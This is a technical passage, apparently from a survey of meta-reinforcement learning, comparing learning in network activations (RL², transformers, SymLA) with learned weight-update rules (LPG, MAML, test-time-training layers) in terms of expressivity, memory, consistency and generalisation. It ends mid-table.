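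Even ordinary training produces sums of outer products. As Kirsch and colleagues write it, backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the product of the layer's input and an error term. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this structure to rewrite a trained linear layer as attention over its training examples:

Wx = W₀x + Σⱼ eⱼ(xⱼ · x),

where W₀ is the layer's starting matrix, xⱼ an earlier input and eⱼ its error signal, including the step size. The formula applies to a linear layer in an LPG agent as well as to a fast-weight memory. The form of the stored information therefore can't tell us which route a system belongs to.

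### Hidden states trained by gradient descent

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, turn the hidden state into a small model f with weights W. Their *test-time-training layers* are parts of a language model. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, three learned matrices produce a key, a value and a query. The layer takes a gradient step on

ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

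and then outputs f(q; W). The outer loop trains the three matrices, the step size and the starting weights W₀ to make the whole network better at predicting text. Each new sequence starts from the same W₀.

If f is linear and W₀ is zero, the gradient at W₀ is −2(v ⊗ k), and a step of size ½ adds v ⊗ k to W. A layer that takes all its gradients at W₀ is therefore the same as linear attention. By the same calculation, the bandit's table of counts is a model trained by gradient descent. If the layer instead takes each gradient at the current W, it follows the delta rule.

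In a model with 125 million parameters, Sun and colleagues compared taking all gradients at W₀ with recomputing them from the current W after every 16 tokens. Recomputing them reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement from any single design change they tested.

Researchers use different names for W, but they all mean numbers that the inner loop changes while other weights stay frozen. Sun and colleagues call it "merely a hidden state, not a parameter" of the outer loop. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) calls its own recurrent state "the adapted parameter", and *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) uses "fast weights" for parameters that change during inference.

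The outer loop learns the matrices that determine the target v, so it controls what the inner model should predict, much as it does in LPG. But LPG's rule can set targets for many agents, while these matrices are specific to one layer. The inner loss also contains no reward. A reinforcement-learning agent that received rewards as input could use such a layer as its memory, but these experiments test only prediction.

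### Ordinary weights that change during use

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) goes further and changes ordinary feed-forward layers in a transformer. Its model, TTT-E2E, reads about 1,000 tokens and then takes a gradient step on its errors in predicting them. This step changes only the last quarter of the transformer's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pre-training.

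As in MAML, the outer loop trains starting weights from which a few gradient steps work well. In a small experiment without attention, Tandon and colleagues applied the same updates to meta-trained and conventionally trained weights. The conventionally trained model did only slightly better than a model with no updates, while the meta-trained one almost matched a model with full attention. The learned starting weights, unlike gradient descent itself, are not easy to apply to another network.

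TTT-E2E clearly changes its weights by the first criterion, but Tandon and colleagues also describe it as a recurrent network with a single recurrent layer. In a 760-million-parameter model, that layer's hidden state consists of 88 million weights, compared with 48 units in Wang and colleagues' bandit network.

Even a larger state doesn't retain everything in the context. With 128,000 tokens of context, a TTT-E2E model with three billion parameters predicted text slightly better on average than one with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster. But when the models had to retrieve a password hidden in a text of that length, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. A model that made no weight updates and could attend only to the most recent 8,000 tokens scored 7%. The updates had improved general prediction but didn't preserve this kind of detail.

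Later systems differ in which weights they update and what those weights learn to predict. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes In-Place TTT, which also updates existing feed-forward layers. The paper's own method trains fast weights to predict the network's internal representation at the next position.

### Does the inner loss describe the learning?

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested whether test-time training layers that learn to map keys to values work by reducing their inner loss, as the name suggests. They reversed the sign of every inner gradient, so that each step increased the inner loss, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. In a separate test on trained models, extra inner steps reduced the inner loss but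 made the models worse at their actual tasks.

A reversed update can work in the bandit table. If each pull subtracts v ⊗ k, the final matrix is [−3 −1; −1 0], which still contains all four counts. The later layers only have to learn to flip the sign.

Liu and colleagues prove that many of these layers are a form of linear attention, even when the inner model has several layers. They conclude that the inner loop doesn't perform meta-learning in the conventional sense. Their experiments show that the inner loss can be a poor guide to what a layer does, but the equivalence doesn't rule out learning within a sequence. Linear attention also updates a memory, and an agent with the sign-flipped table could learn the bandit just as well as before.

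The proof requires an inner model whose final layer is linear and has no bias term. It also does not cover systems like TTT-E2E, where the inner loss is the prediction error that the outer loop minimises. Reversing the inner updates in such a system would directly train the model to predict worse.

### Update rules with a memory

A learned update rule can also have a hidden state of its own. Luo and Li write the general form as

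(F′, z′) = U(F, z, D; η),

where F is the agent's policy, z the rule's internal state, D the new experience and η the frozen meta-parameters. LPG has no such z, because its LSTM starts afresh at every update. If the experience and the agent's outputs are the same, LPG's rule gives the same targets early and late in a lifetime. A rule with a persistent state can give different ones.

A familiar hand-designed example is gradient descent with *momentum*, which keeps a running total m of past gradients:

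m ← 0.9m + g,  w ← w − 0.1m.

If the momentum m starts at zero and the gradient g is 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, the weight w moves by 0.1 and then by another 0.09. The second move comes entirely from the first gradient. Behrouz and colleagues therefore treat momentum as a memory of past gradients.

In Disco103, z lasts for the agent's whole lifetime. The network that updates it could, for example, detect that progress has stalled and make larger changes to the policy. That would be learning in the rule's activations, nested inside a process that changes the agent's weights. To test for it, a researcher could clear z halfway through a lifetime, leave the agent's weights alone, and see whether learning changes. Luo and Li's reset experiments don't test this, because they replaced the agent's partner and kept both the agent's policy and z.

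Luo and Li point out that the policy and z continue to change after η is frozen. The replay buffer and the optimiser's statistics also continue to change. A researcher applies the rule to a new agent by copying η and starting with a fresh z.

SymLA, which Kirsch and colleagues built with small recurrent networks in place of weights, also belongs to both routes, but it starts from the opposite one.

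### A difference of degree

| System | What changes within a task | Can the learned part train a different network? | How long the changes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | A hidden vector, at every step | No | Until the next task |
| Linear attention | A matrix, at every token | No | Until the sequence ends, or less with decay |
| TTT-E2E | Feed-forward weights, about every 1,000 tokens | No | Until the next sequence |
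| LPG | The agent's weights, every 20 steps in meta-training | Yes | As long as someone keeps the agent |
| Disco103 | The agent's weights and the rule's own state | Yes | The weights as long as someone keeps the agent, the rule's state for one lifetime |

Behrouz and colleagues offer a good argument for treating the distinction as one of degree. They order the parts of a system by *update frequency*, the number of updates per unit of time. In a trained transformer, they assign attention an infinite frequency and the feed-forward layers a frequency of zero. Their design adds layers with frequencies in between. Layers that update more often adapt faster but keep information for less time.

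Whoever runs the system also partly decides how long a change lasts. TTT-E2E loses what it has learned from a document because it returns to its starting weights before the next one. If a user kept the changed weights, the same updates would become long-term learning. A user could also save RL²'s hidden vector and restore it later.

Behrouz and colleagues call pre-training a form of in-context learning, with the entire training set as the context. This is a reasonable description of the shared mathematics, but in practice what a language model learns from one conversation usually disappears with the context, whereas its pre-trained weights affect every conversation.

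Which criterion matters depends on the question. To find out whether an agent can still learn after its developers freeze some of its parameters, we need to list every number that still changes, whether it is called a weight or an activation. To predict what the agent will retain in its next task, we need to know how fast those numbers fade and when they reset. Both of these vary by degree. Whether a discovered algorithm can train other agents depends on its inputs and outputs, and RL² and LPG still differ sharply in this respect. RL²'s recurrent weights could not train another network even if its hidden vector changed more slowly.

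## Which learning algorithms each route can express

Saying that a route "can" run a learning algorithm may mean that suitable meta-parameters exist, that the agent's memory can hold what the algorithm has to remember, or that the outer loop would find it. The statement can easily be true in one of these senses and false in another. For example, Duan and colleagues' recurrent network could imitate the Gittins index on a 50-armed bandit, but reinforcement learning had not found the weights for it.

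### A learning algorithm inside fixed weights

The one-weight bandit agent shows how a network can learn without changing its weights. With σ(w) for its probability of pulling the left arm, the agent changes its weight by

w ← w + r(a − σ(w)),

where r is the reward and a is 1 for a left pull and 0 for a right pull.

Suppose a recurrent network stores the same number in a hidden unit h. At each step it has to compute h + r(a − σ(h)) and output σ(h). Neither formula changes during the task, so frozen weights can compute both. After a win on the left arm, h rises from 0 to 0.5. If the network then wins on the right arm, h falls to about −0.12. The network chooses each arm with the same probability as the agent that changes its weight.

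The argument also works for larger agents. The hidden state would hold all of an agent's weights, and the recurrent network would compute the agent's actions and weight updates. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) starts from the universal approximation theorem, by which a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A large enough recurrent network can therefore approximate each step of the agent's behavior and learning, and with small enough errors it can follow the agent for a lifetime of any given length. This includes an agent trained by LPG, if the hidden state also has room for the latest 20 steps of experience. In principle, then, learning in activations can reproduce what a learned update rule does.

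The idea that a network with fixed weights can learn goes back at least to *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn*, a 1990 conference paper by Cotter and Conwell cited in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024). *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* (2007) later offered an existence proof for one kind of task.

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs explicit weights that let a simplified transformer run several value-learning algorithms, including TD(λ), in its forward pass. One of them updates two estimates in parallel and needs an extra input row as working memory. The paper leaves open whether training would produce three of these algorithms. All three only estimate values, so an agent would still need a way to choose actions.

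There is also a more direct argument that RL² can express the best learner for its tasks. That learner is a function of the history, and Beck and colleagues point out that a network that can represent any such function is therefore sufficient, even if it contains nothing like a human-designed algorithm.

### Gradient descent from chosen starting weights

A weight-update rule that can write any new weights is just as expressive as a learning algorithm implemented in activations. Finn and Levine point out that the rule could copy its data into some of the agent's weights, and the rest of the network could then process the data. It is less obvious how expressive the rule is if it has to be ordinary gradient descent and the outer loop chooses only the starting weights, as in MAML.

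Finn and Levine answer this for supervised learning, where the data are inputs x with correct labels y. They treat a learning algorithm as a function that takes training examples and a new input x*, and returns a prediction for x*. Their theorem is that for any continuous function of this kind there is a deep network, with starting weights θ₀, that approximates it as closely as desired after a single gradient step:

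f(x*; θ₀ − α∇ℓ(θ₀)) ≈ target(x, y, x*).

Here ℓ is the loss on the training example, and the result holds on a bounded region. With several examples, the network can approximate any such function that does not depend on their order.

This is surprising because one gradient step on one example changes each weight matrix by only a single outer product, like one addition to a fast-weight memory. The proof gets around this by multiplying N matrices in a row, which allows N such changes at once. For the new input, they change the network's internal vector by

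−α Σᵢ Aᵢ e(y) kᵢ(x, x*),

where e(y) is an error signal that carries the label, kᵢ compares the two inputs, and Aᵢ is a matrix set in advance. In the simplest version, kᵢ is 1 if the pair (x, x*) falls into cell i of a grid and 0 otherwise. The sum then identifies both the cell and the label, and the last layers look up the answer. The gradient step only writes the data into the weights, while the learning algorithm is already there in θ₀.

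Finn and Levine acknowledge that this construction is inefficient. If x and x* can each take ten values, it needs about 100 layers to cover the 100 pairs. With more examples, the sum counts each kind of example, much like the wins and losses in the bandit, so it doesn't depend on their order.

The theorem requires a deep network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and a step size α small enough that terms in α² are negligible. It also requires a loss whose gradient determines the label. With squared error and a prediction of 0, the gradient is −2y, so the label is easy to recover. With absolute error and the same prediction, the gradient is −1 for every positive label, so labels of 0.3 and 30 produce the same update and no later layer can distinguish them. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, meets the condition.

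Finn and Levine tested the effect of depth by using MAML to learn cubic polynomials from 40 examples with one gradient step. Each network had about 40,000 parameters, divided among one to five hidden layers. MAML did better with more layers. A network that received the polynomial's coefficients directly gained nothing from a second layer, so the extra depth helped MAML learn the polynomials rather than represent them.

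The theorem doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the agent gets rewards instead of labels and has to collect its own data. Policy gradients can lose information, as the absolute error does. An ideal learner would switch away from the left arm after ten losses in a row, but the one-weight bandit agent ignores its losses, so no starting weight lets it do this.

### What LPG's rule cannot store

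LPG is outside the theorem's scope for another reason. The theorem requires starting weights chosen to encode the learning algorithm, whereas Oh and colleagues optimise LPG's rule for average performance over random starting weights, so the outer loop can't store anything useful in an agent's weights before its lifetime begins. The existence of one good set of starting weights doesn't imply that any single rule works well from nearly all starting weights.

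The rule's inputs also limit what it can express, because they include neither the observation nor the identity of the chosen action. Suppose the reward is in the top right corner of a grid in every training task. RL² can store this in its frozen weights and walk to that corner in the first episode. LPG can't, because its rule would receive the same inputs on a mirror image of the grid. If the agent is a table with random starting entries, its average learning curve must be the same on both grids. Every new agent has to find the corner for itself.

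In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, RL² learned to pull the last arm first and use that arm's reward to identify the good arm. LPG can't express this strategy. A new agent pulls the last arm first only one time in eleven, averaged over starting weights. If it then receives a reward of 0.2, which identifies arm 2 as the good arm, LPG's rule can raise or lower the probability of pulling the last arm again, but it can't raise the probability of pulling arm 2 in particular.

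LPG's rule can store general knowledge about rewards and learning, such as how soon to commit to an action that has been rewarded. Its predictions also let an agent distinguish states after some experience. Jackson and colleagues note that these predictions could encode more than values, such as how often the agent visits a state, which could help it explore. But the predictions are meaningless in a new agent, so each agent has to build up this information again during its lifetime.

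The two routes are therefore not equally expressive. A large enough RL² network can represent the best learner for any meta-training distribution, but LPG can't if that learner needs prior knowledge of particular observations or actions.

### How much fits in memory

The argument for fixed weights assumes that the hidden state is large enough, which is often false in practice. An LSTM with 256 units carries two numbers per unit from one step to the next, or 512 in total. A small agent network with 33 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 4 outputs has

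(33 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 4 + 4) = 6,596

weights and biases. To simulate the training of this small network with one state number per weight, an LSTM would need 3,298 units. If it received 38 inputs per step, its own recurrent layer would then have about 44 million weights, because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of units. Those weights stay frozen during a lifetime, so they can't store anything new about the task.

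The comparison of 512 with 6,596 exaggerates the practical difference. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, and a precise number can hold more than one fact. The state also needs to record only what distinguishes the current task from others in the meta-training distribution. For a 13 × 13 grid with five actions, a full table of action values has 845 entries, more than 512, but if only the goal's position varies, two coordinates are enough. A small state is a more serious limit when the tasks have little in common.

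A transformer has a different limit, because its context grows. If every step adds 33 numbers for the observation, 4 for the action and 1 for the reward, the context contains more than 6,596 numbers after 174 steps. The transformer doesn't have to select in advance what to keep, but it must compare each new step with all the earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons per attention head over 1,000 steps. Once the context is full, the oldest experience is dropped. An agent that learns in its weights has the same amount of storage after 30 million steps as at the start, and early experience can still affect the weights after the data are gone.

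A larger memory is useful only if the network learns during training to use it. Laskin and colleagues compared a four-layer transformer with an LSTM as the network in RL² on Dark Room, the grid with a hidden goal. Both reached similar final performance, but all the transformers were less stable in training, so the team used the LSTM for its other RL² experiments.

### Consistency

A learning algorithm is *consistent* if, given unlimited data from any task, it eventually finds the best solution. A consistent algorithm can still learn very slowly, and it can start out worse than an inconsistent one.

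Researchers usually call MAML consistent because it learns by gradient descent, and RL² inconsistent because nothing guarantees that its hidden state can represent an unfamiliar task or that its frozen weights will respond to that state correctly. A fixed-weight network could implement a consistent algorithm, at least until its memory runs out. But the outer loop rewards only performance on the training tasks within the training lifetime, and a network that always favours the first arm can score well on those tasks.

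Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether the distinction matters with a limited amount of data. They concede that even gradient-based deep reinforcement learning usually has no theoretical guarantee. They therefore measured a *consistency score*,

(R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained),

where each R is a return on a new task. R_adapted belongs to the meta-trained agent after it has adapted, R_untrained to a network with its initial weights, and R_scratch to the same network after ordinary training on the new task. If these returns are −36, −100 and −20, the score is 64/80 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the meta-trained agent does as well as one trained from scratch.

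All the test tasks were outside the meta-training distribution. In the navigation tasks, an agent that had learned to find goals on the left side of a circle had to find goals on the right, at the top or at the bottom. The sparse version of these tasks gave a reward only near the goal. Other tests changed the speed or direction of a simulated running robot called Cheetah, or replaced it with a four-legged one called Ant. Xiong and colleagues tested RL² both with frozen weights and with gradient updates to the whole network on the new task.

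| Average consistency score | MAML | RL², frozen weights | RL², gradient updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.80 | −0.49 | 0.52 |
| Navigation with sparse rewards | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Cheetah, new target speeds | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Cheetah, from target speed to running as far as possible | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Between Cheetah and Ant | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

MAML adapted well in four of the five tests, while RL² with frozen weights mostly failed. Gradient updates improved RL² in every test and helped VariBAD even more. VariBAD is a related method that uses a separate network to infer the task. With gradient updates, it matched or beat MAML in all but the last test.

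MAML's failure with sparse rewards shows why the label "consistent" can mislead. The agent kept exploring the region where the training goals had been and never received a reward, so its gradient was exactly zero throughout. VariBAD sometimes escaped this failure because updates to its other components also changed the agent's behaviour, but Xiong and colleagues describe this effect as quite random.

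The methods in the table differ in how long they adapted as well as in whether their weights changed. RL² with frozen weights adapted over a few episodes, while the methods with gradient updates had 2 million to 10 million steps. An RL² network trained for much longer lifetimes might do better, although it would still have no guarantee. Each result comes from only three training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

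When Xiong and colleagues applied gradient updates to RL², they reset its hidden state before every episode. The agent could then retain information between episodes only in its weights, so this version used the meta-trained network mainly as a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. That starting point was often poor in the first navigation test, where RL² and VariBAD took longer than a new agent to reach their best performance on most of the unfamiliar tasks. Someone also has to decide when to begin the updates, since leaving them on all the time could slightly reduce performance on familiar tasks.

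These experiments support weight updates as a way to continue learning outside the meta-training distribution, but they don't test learned update rules, because MAML and both versions with gradient updates used human-designed ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that inconsistency could be harder to overcome when the outer loop learns a loss function. Agents trained with Evolved Policy Gradients kept changing their weights but got worse when they ran for longer than in meta-training. LPG has no guarantee of consistency either, because its rule need not follow the gradient of the return.

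### RL³: ordinary reinforcement learning as an input

Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2025), in *RL³*, try to give RL² the long-term behaviour of ordinary reinforcement learning without changing its weights. In each new task, a human-designed algorithm estimates the return for every action. The RL² network receives its usual inputs, these estimates for the current state, and a count of how often the agent has taken each action in that state. The estimates and counts persist between episodes and reset when a new task begins.

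To compute the estimates, the algorithm records which states and rewards have followed each action, builds a model of the task from these records, and repeatedly applies

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the average observed reward and P the estimated probability of each next state. The table of values has a fixed size for a given set of states and actions, however long the history becomes.

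In the two-armed bandit, this summary, the estimate and count for each arm, keeps everything the agent needs. After three wins and one loss on the left arm, the estimate is 0.75 and the count is 4, so the number of wins is 0.75 × 4 = 3. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the estimates and counts are sufficient for any bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 and a known prior. Estimates and counts aren't always sufficient when rewards follow normal distributions with unknown variances. An arm that paid 0 and 2 has the same average and count as an arm that paid 1 twice, but it looks much more variable.

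With enough exploration, the action-value estimates approach the true values, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate then behaves optimally without needing the history. RL³ therefore receives estimates from a consistent algorithm, but its network may not use them, so the whole system is not guaranteed to become optimal.

Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with a version of RL² that used the same kind of transformer. On five-armed bandits, RL³'s additional inputs made little difference. RL³ scored 77.5 and RL² scored 76.9 after 100 pulls, and they scored 393.2 and 392.1 after 500 pulls, with standard errors of about 2.6. When the payout probabilities came from a different distribution than in training, RL³ scored 434.9 and RL² scored 430.2, a difference of less than two standard errors. The transformer version of RL² was not an especially strong baseline, since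 Duan and colleagues had reported 401.6 for their original network on another sample of bandits with five arms and 500 pulls.

The benefit was clearer in longer tasks. On random decision problems with ten states and five actions, the two methods were about equal for lifetimes of up to 500 steps. In longer lifetimes, RL³ continued to improve, while RL² got worse even though its transformer had more data. RL³ was also clearly better in grids with obstacles and slippery squares. It matched RL² with 50% of the meta-training iterations on 11 × 11 grids and 30% on 13 × 13 grids. When Bhatia and colleagues removed most of the randomness from the agent's movements, RL³'s score rose by 80% more than RL²'s, probably because value estimates converge faster when actions have predictable results.

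Computing the estimates roughly doubled the running time on the larger grids. A faster version, which treated pairs of neighbouring squares as one state, added only 10% to the running time and achieved about 90% of RL³'s score on the standard 13 × 13 grid. The method suits these tasks particularly well because they have few states and the agent always knows which one it is in. Continuous or partly hidden states would require a different way to estimate values.

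RL³'s improvement over RL² is good evidence that a general-purpose summary can help a network that learns in its activations, especially in long lifetimes. It is weaker evidence about the learned part of RL³, because Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ only with RL². Their results don't show how much of its success the human-designed algorithm could have achieved alone with a simple exploration strategy.

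## Generalisation to unfamiliar tasks

A learned algorithm can do well on tasks from its meta-training distribution and fail on others. Learned update rules have had some striking successes outside that distribution. LPG's rule trained Atari agents after meta-training on small grids and chains, whereas an RL² robot that had always found its goals on the right kept walking right when the goals moved left. In their 2021 work on symmetries, Kirsch and colleagues suggest that such differences in generalisation may come from the structure of the learner rather than from whether it changes weights or activations.

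### The symmetry argument

Their argument has three premises.

1. Backpropagation, which LPG and similar methods use to change an agent's weights, applies one rule to every weight, works for a network of any size, and ignores the order of inputs and outputs.
2. An ordinary recurrent network that learns in its activations has none of these symmetries.
3. Without them, the outer loop can fit the learning algorithm to accidental features of the training tasks, such as which action comes first in the list.

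If this is right, a network that learns in its activations should generalise better once it has the same symmetries.

For the first premise, take the weight w_ab that connects input a to output b in a dense layer, where every input connects to every output. Backpropagation changes it by

Δw_ab = −α x_a δ_b,

where x_a is the input, δ_b the error signal at the output and α the step size. Nothing in the formula depends on which input or output it is. If a researcher adds an input, the same formula covers the new weights. If two inputs trade places, their weight changes trade places too. The starting weights are random draws from a single distribution, so the average learning curve stays the same.

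This symmetry does not always hold. A convolutional network treats neighbouring pixels as related, so shuffling an image's pixels would harm its performance. A learned loss could also break the symmetry by treating one action differently from another. LPG avoids this because its rule receives only the probability of the chosen action, and MetaGenRL avoids it because its loss network processes all actions identically.

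In a simple recurrent network, unit b of the hidden state changes according to

h_b ← σ(Σ_a u_a v_ab),

where u lists the previous hidden state, the observation, the reward and the last action, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The v_ab are meta-parameters, and the outer loop sets each one separately. One unit can therefore follow a different learning rule from its neighbour. The network also can't accept an extra action, because training has set no weights for it.

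The two-armed bandit illustrates the third premise. Suppose the first arm wins with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1 in every training task. A network that always pulls the first arm earns 90 on average over 100 pulls. A network that begins without a preference earns 0.5 on average on its first pull instead of 0.9, so the outer loop trains the network to prefer the first arm from the start. If the two arms then swap probabilities, the trained network keeps pulling the first arm and earns 10 on average over 100 pulls, because its rewards no longer affect its choices.

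A policy-gradient agent that starts with equal probabilities can't inherit this habit. A win on either arm raises that arm's probability by the same amount. At the start, nine in ten of the agent's wins come from the first arm, so it learns to prefer that arm. When the arms are swapped, it learns to prefer the second arm equally fast.

The example depends on the training tasks all being alike. If the second arm were the good one in one training task in ten, the odds in favour of the first arm would start at 9 to 1. One loss on the first arm would make the odds even, and another would make them 9 to 1 in favour of the second arm. To maximise its training reward, a recurrent network would then have to switch arms after two losses at the start. The missing symmetries make overfitting possible, but whether it happens also depends on the training tasks.

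### A small network in place of each weight

To test the argument, Kirsch and colleagues built *symmetric learning agents*, or SymLA. They adapted Variable Shared Meta Learning (VSML), a supervised learning method that Kirsch and Schmidhuber introduced in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020). VSML replaces each weight of an ordinary layer with a small LSTM. The LSTMs share the same frozen parameters, but each has its own hidden state. A layer with four inputs and two outputs therefore has eight hidden states and one set of meta-parameters.

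In simplified form, the LSTM between input a and output b updates its state h_ab by

h_ab ← f(h_ab, m_a, n_b, r),

where m_a is a message from the input side, n_b a message from the output side and r the reward. In SymLA, each number in the observation enters through the messages m, and the previous action enters through the messages n. The LSTMs update their states, and the agent adds up their outputs for each action:

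score_b = Σ_a g(h_ab).

It converts the scores into probabilities and samples an action. The layer also feeds its messages back to itself so that the LSTMs can coordinate, and it updates twice for every environment step.

The hidden states serve as weights because they start at random values, change with experience, and determine how observations affect actions. Since every LSTM runs the same function f and the sums don't depend on order, SymLA has all three symmetries of backpropagation without using backpropagation during a lifetime.

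VSML also reverses the usual proportion between meta-parameters and memory, meaning the numbers that change during a task. A recurrent network with n units has roughly n² meta-parameters and n numbers in memory. In Kirsch and Schmidhuber's experiments, VSML had 2,400 meta-parameters and about 257,200 numbers in memory, which leaves the outer loop little room to store facts about particular tasks.

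Kirsch and Schmidhuber first trained the LSTMs to imitate backpropagation. The resulting single-layer system learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 90% accuracy, and reached 80% on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images not used in the imitation training. They then used the outer loop to search for a new learning algorithm on MNIST. The algorithm it found learned faster than gradient descent with one update per image, and it also worked on Fashion MNIST, where an ordinary recurrent network failed, but it sometimes stopped improving too early.

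### SymLA on new tasks

SymLA's outer loop maximised total reward over a lifetime, as in RL². It used evolution strategies with 512 altered copies of the meta-parameters. On five kinds of two-armed bandit, SymLA performed about as well as an ordinary recurrent network. Kirsch and colleagues expected this, because neither arm was better on average in training and the symmetries could offer little benefit.

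The next experiment changed the number of arms between training and testing, which an ordinary recurrent network can't accommodate. The table gives SymLA's average regret over 100 pulls, with payout probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The last row is the expected regret of random pulls, which for n arms is 100 × (n/(n + 1) − 1/2).

| Arms in training | Tested on 2 arms | 8 arms | 10 arms | 12 arms |
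|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Random pulls | 16.7 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 42.3 |

SymLA's symmetries let it run on a bandit with any number of arms, but they don't ensure that it learns well on all of them. The learned algorithm transfers between 8 and 12 arms almost without loss. On two arms it does much worse than a version trained on two arms, which had a regret of 4.2, and the version trained on 12 arms does worse than an agent that ignores its rewards. Transfer from two arms to more arms also failed, because training on two arms alone produced a specialised algorithm.

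The next tests used three classic control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot and MountainCar. Kirsch and colleagues trained SymLA and the recurrent network on each one, then shuffled the order of the observations and actions. SymLA performed as well as before, while the recurrent network failed. This mainly confirms SymLA's design, which guarantees that order makes no difference. The unshuffled result is more informative, because SymLA did about as well as the recurrent network even though it had to find out in every lifetime which number was the pole's angle and which action pushed the cart left.

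In a small grid world, the agent could collect a heart worth +1 or a trap worth −1. The recurrent network collected hearts from the first episode. When Kirsch and colleagues swapped the two rewards, it still collected hearts and lost points. SymLA's score began near zero in both versions, and it gradually learned which object to collect. On the original task it had not caught up with the recurrent network by the end of the test, because a symmetric learner can't retain from meta-training that hearts are rewarded. Similarly, LPG can't retain the location of a reward that is always in one corner.

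Finally, Kirsch and colleagues trained SymLA on a grid world that gave a reward for each step towards a target, and tested it on CartPole. Unlike the recurrent network, SymLA improved on a random policy over the lifetime. This is SymLA's most impressive result, since the two tasks have little in common. However, they made the transfer easier by mixing the observations with a new random matrix in every training lifetime, because the grid world's observations are binary and CartPole's are continuous.

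The symmetries require much more computation. With 16 units in each LSTM, SymLA takes about 256 times as much computation as a recurrent network with as many weights as SymLA has LSTMs, though fewer LSTMs may be enough in practice.

### Structure and the place of learning

SymLA keeps all its weights frozen during a lifetime and learns in its activations, as RL² does. Yet it generalises more like a learned update rule, both in what it can transfer and in what it must relearn. Where learning happens therefore can't fully explain why RL² and LPG generalise differently. At least part of the difference comes from structure that LPG gets from backpropagation and RL² lacks.

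It is less clear which part of the structure is responsible for the generalisation. SymLA has more symmetry than a recurrent network, but it also has far more memory for each meta-parameter. Learned loss functions share both features. MetaGenRL's loss network had about 15,000 parameters and trained agents with 384,000. In the MetaGenRL paper, Kirsch and colleagues suggested that a small rule that can't change the policy directly has fewer ways to overfit. Kirsch and Schmidhuber think other restrictions on the meta-parameters could conceivably generalise as well as VSML.

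A transformer called Headless-AD provides some evidence that symmetry helps even without SymLA's form of weight sharing. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) modifies Algorithm Distillation so that a random vector represents each action. The transformer outputs a vector, and the agent takes the action whose vector is most similar, so a position in the list of actions no longer has a fixed meaning. After a single round of training on bandits or a grid world, Headless-AD could use action sets of a new size, content and order. In several settings it outperformed models trained for one particular action set. This evidence applies only to symmetry in actions, because Headless-AD doesn't make the learner symmetric in its observations.

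### Generality from many tasks

A designer can also keep an ordinary network and train it on so many tasks that memorising them stops working. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tried this with image classification. They made each new task from MNIST by multiplying the pixels of every image by a random matrix A and shuffling the ten labels with a permutation ρ:

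(x, y) → (Ax, ρ(y)).

Within a task, the same matrix transforms every image and the same permutation reassigns every label. Both change between tasks, so a handwritten seven might have the label 2 in one task and 9 in another. The transformer reads 100 images from one task, each followed by its correct label, and predicts each label before seeing it. Kirsch and colleagues tested whether the transformer learns in context by comparing its accuracy at the end of the sequence with its accuracy at the start.

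The results depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all, so it classified images from familiar tasks correctly from the first one and didn't improve. With more tasks, it improved over the sequence, but only on tasks from its training set, so it was using the examples to identify the task. With 8,192 tasks or more, a large enough transformer also improved on new random matrices and even on Fashion MNIST. The change was abrupt, and when training was repeated with about 6,000 tasks, almost every run ended up either memorising or generalising.

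Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that early RL² agents also relied on task identification. If it is correct, those agents may have needed more tasks rather than a new architecture. The random matrices and shuffled labels give no input or label a fixed meaning, so the transformer has to learn from the data much of the symmetry that SymLA has by design.

A transformer can still learn a general learning algorithm from a biased training set. With uniformly shuffled labels, the transformer often made almost no progress for tens of thousands of training steps, then suddenly began to learn in context. Kirsch and colleagues eliminated this delay by using the same label permutation for a large part of each batch. The transformer first memorised the common permutation and then learned the general algorithm. Similarly, in a bandit task where the first arm is usually the best, learning is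 still useful unless there are too few exceptions.

### The size of the memory

Kirsch and colleagues also compared several learners on the same classification tasks. The table gives each learner's accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples, where guessing would give 10%. All the meta-trained methods were trained on tasks made from MNIST. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs.

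| Learner | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
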